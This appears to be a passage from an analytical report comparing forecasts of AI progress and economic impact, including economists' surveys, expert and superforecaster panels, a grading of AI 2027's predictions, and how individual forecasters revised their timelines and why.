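The economists nonetheless expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5%. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, compared with 18% a year in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

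Some economists explained that human labour would hold back some sectors, that power plants take years to build, and that electrification and computers took decades to raise productivity. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are reasonable reasons to expect a delay, but earlier technologies are a weaker guide to AI that could replace a chief executive.

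Later surveys and meetings produced similar views. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a spring survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In every group, about four people in five expected life in late 2030 to be much the same as in 2026. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use was "wide but shallow". They also warned that white-collar workers might suffer a "China shock", a reference to the American factory jobs lost to Chinese imports. Even if automation is gradual nationally, it could therefore cause sudden job losses in particular places or occupations.

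The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts. In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These medians assume that the panel will agree before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a median in the late 2050s.

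The panel underestimated short-term progress. The experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Checking AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, divided the actual pace of change on each measure by the pace the scenario predicted. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July note raised this to about 75%.

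The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in one version of the forecast and 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

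In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had missed, and this may explain some of the improvement since February. They also conceded that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and that the public cared less about AI than they had predicted. They chose the measures and the averaging method themselves, although they published both. Even 65% is fast for a scenario that many readers thought absurd, but these results provide little evidence about its boldest prediction, the explosion after AI automates coding.

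Other forecasters had a similar record for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, about twenty years before the expert panel's date for a similar milestone. Predicting next year's benchmarks correctly evidently doesn't settle the date of full automation, because it is harder to know what score would be enough.

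### Later, then sooner

The forecasters who expect automation soonest have repeatedly changed their dates, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. The AI Futures Project covers the changes up to January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and those from then to April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Greenblatt's forecasts come from two posts, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and the 2026 post on massive software tasks.

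| Forecast | Early 2025 | August 2025 to January 2026 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI matches top experts | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – |
| Lifland, AI matches top experts | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
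| Greenblatt, chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | Just under 30% | – |

*Median dates and one probability, as each forecaster revised them. "Matches top experts" means at virtually all cognitive tasks.*

In November the AI Futures Project moved much further, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Revisions of a year or two are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty. In August, Lifland and colleagues published ranges as well as medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by June 2027 and a 90% chance that one would exist by October 2070.

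Greenblatt's August 2025 revision now looks mistaken, at least about the pace of progress. He had thought a big jump in 2025 was quite plausible, and when it didn't come, he predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that pace would have given about 15 hours by November 2026, but METR reported 27 hours, on harder tasks.

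### New data or shared opinion

The shortening in early 2026 was based partly on data. METR had published a larger set of tasks and results for several new models, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this second change accounts for roughly six months of a revision of about a year and a half.

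The forecasters also influence one another. In August, Kokotajlo assumed that AI's help with coding would grow more slowly than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Lifland recalls that in mid-2024 he moved his forecast to an earlier date at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had earlier dates. The three forecasts are therefore not independent. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but one person's error can then spread to the others.

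Forecasters outside this circle moved in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares 15 forecasts from researchers, company heads and forecasting groups. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. If forecasters can guess which way they will all revise their forecasts next, they are reacting too slowly or following the prevailing mood. This strictly applies only to probabilities for a fixed date, such as Greenblatt's, because a median date can move later simply when another year passes without the event.

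Mood probably played a part in how forecasts changed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours published an explanation of why experts' forecast dates were getting later just as they started getting earlier. Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later compared them to alien tools. Yet Epoch AI's index of capabilities had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024. The change was that agents had become reliable enough for everyday programming.

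### Incentives and selection

AI companies benefit when investors believe that powerful AI is close, but their staff also see unreleased models. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave that about a 6% chance. The AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to the views of company researchers who expect automated research soon, because many other researchers expect it later.

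People who think AI will transform the world soon are also more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Lifland adjusted for this in 2021, which helped to put his median at 2060. A year later he found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. Someone can know that a group is biased towards early dates without knowing by how much, and Lifland seems to have corrected too much.

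The economists have a different bias. The Institute chose people who study AI or technological change, along with famous economists such as Nobel Prize winners, and adjusted the results for those who didn't reply. These economists know how slowly earlier technologies raised output, and they risk little embarrassment by predicting ordinary growth. Superforecasters have proved accurate, but mostly on questions resolved within about a year, so their record supports their 2026 forecasts more than their date of 2047.

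Some of these forecasts can also be checked much sooner than others. The median Kokotajlo gave in 2023 was November 2027, and the economists' scenarios are for 2030. Erdil's original date of 2063 could prove too late at any time before then, but nobody will be able to show that it was too early until that year.
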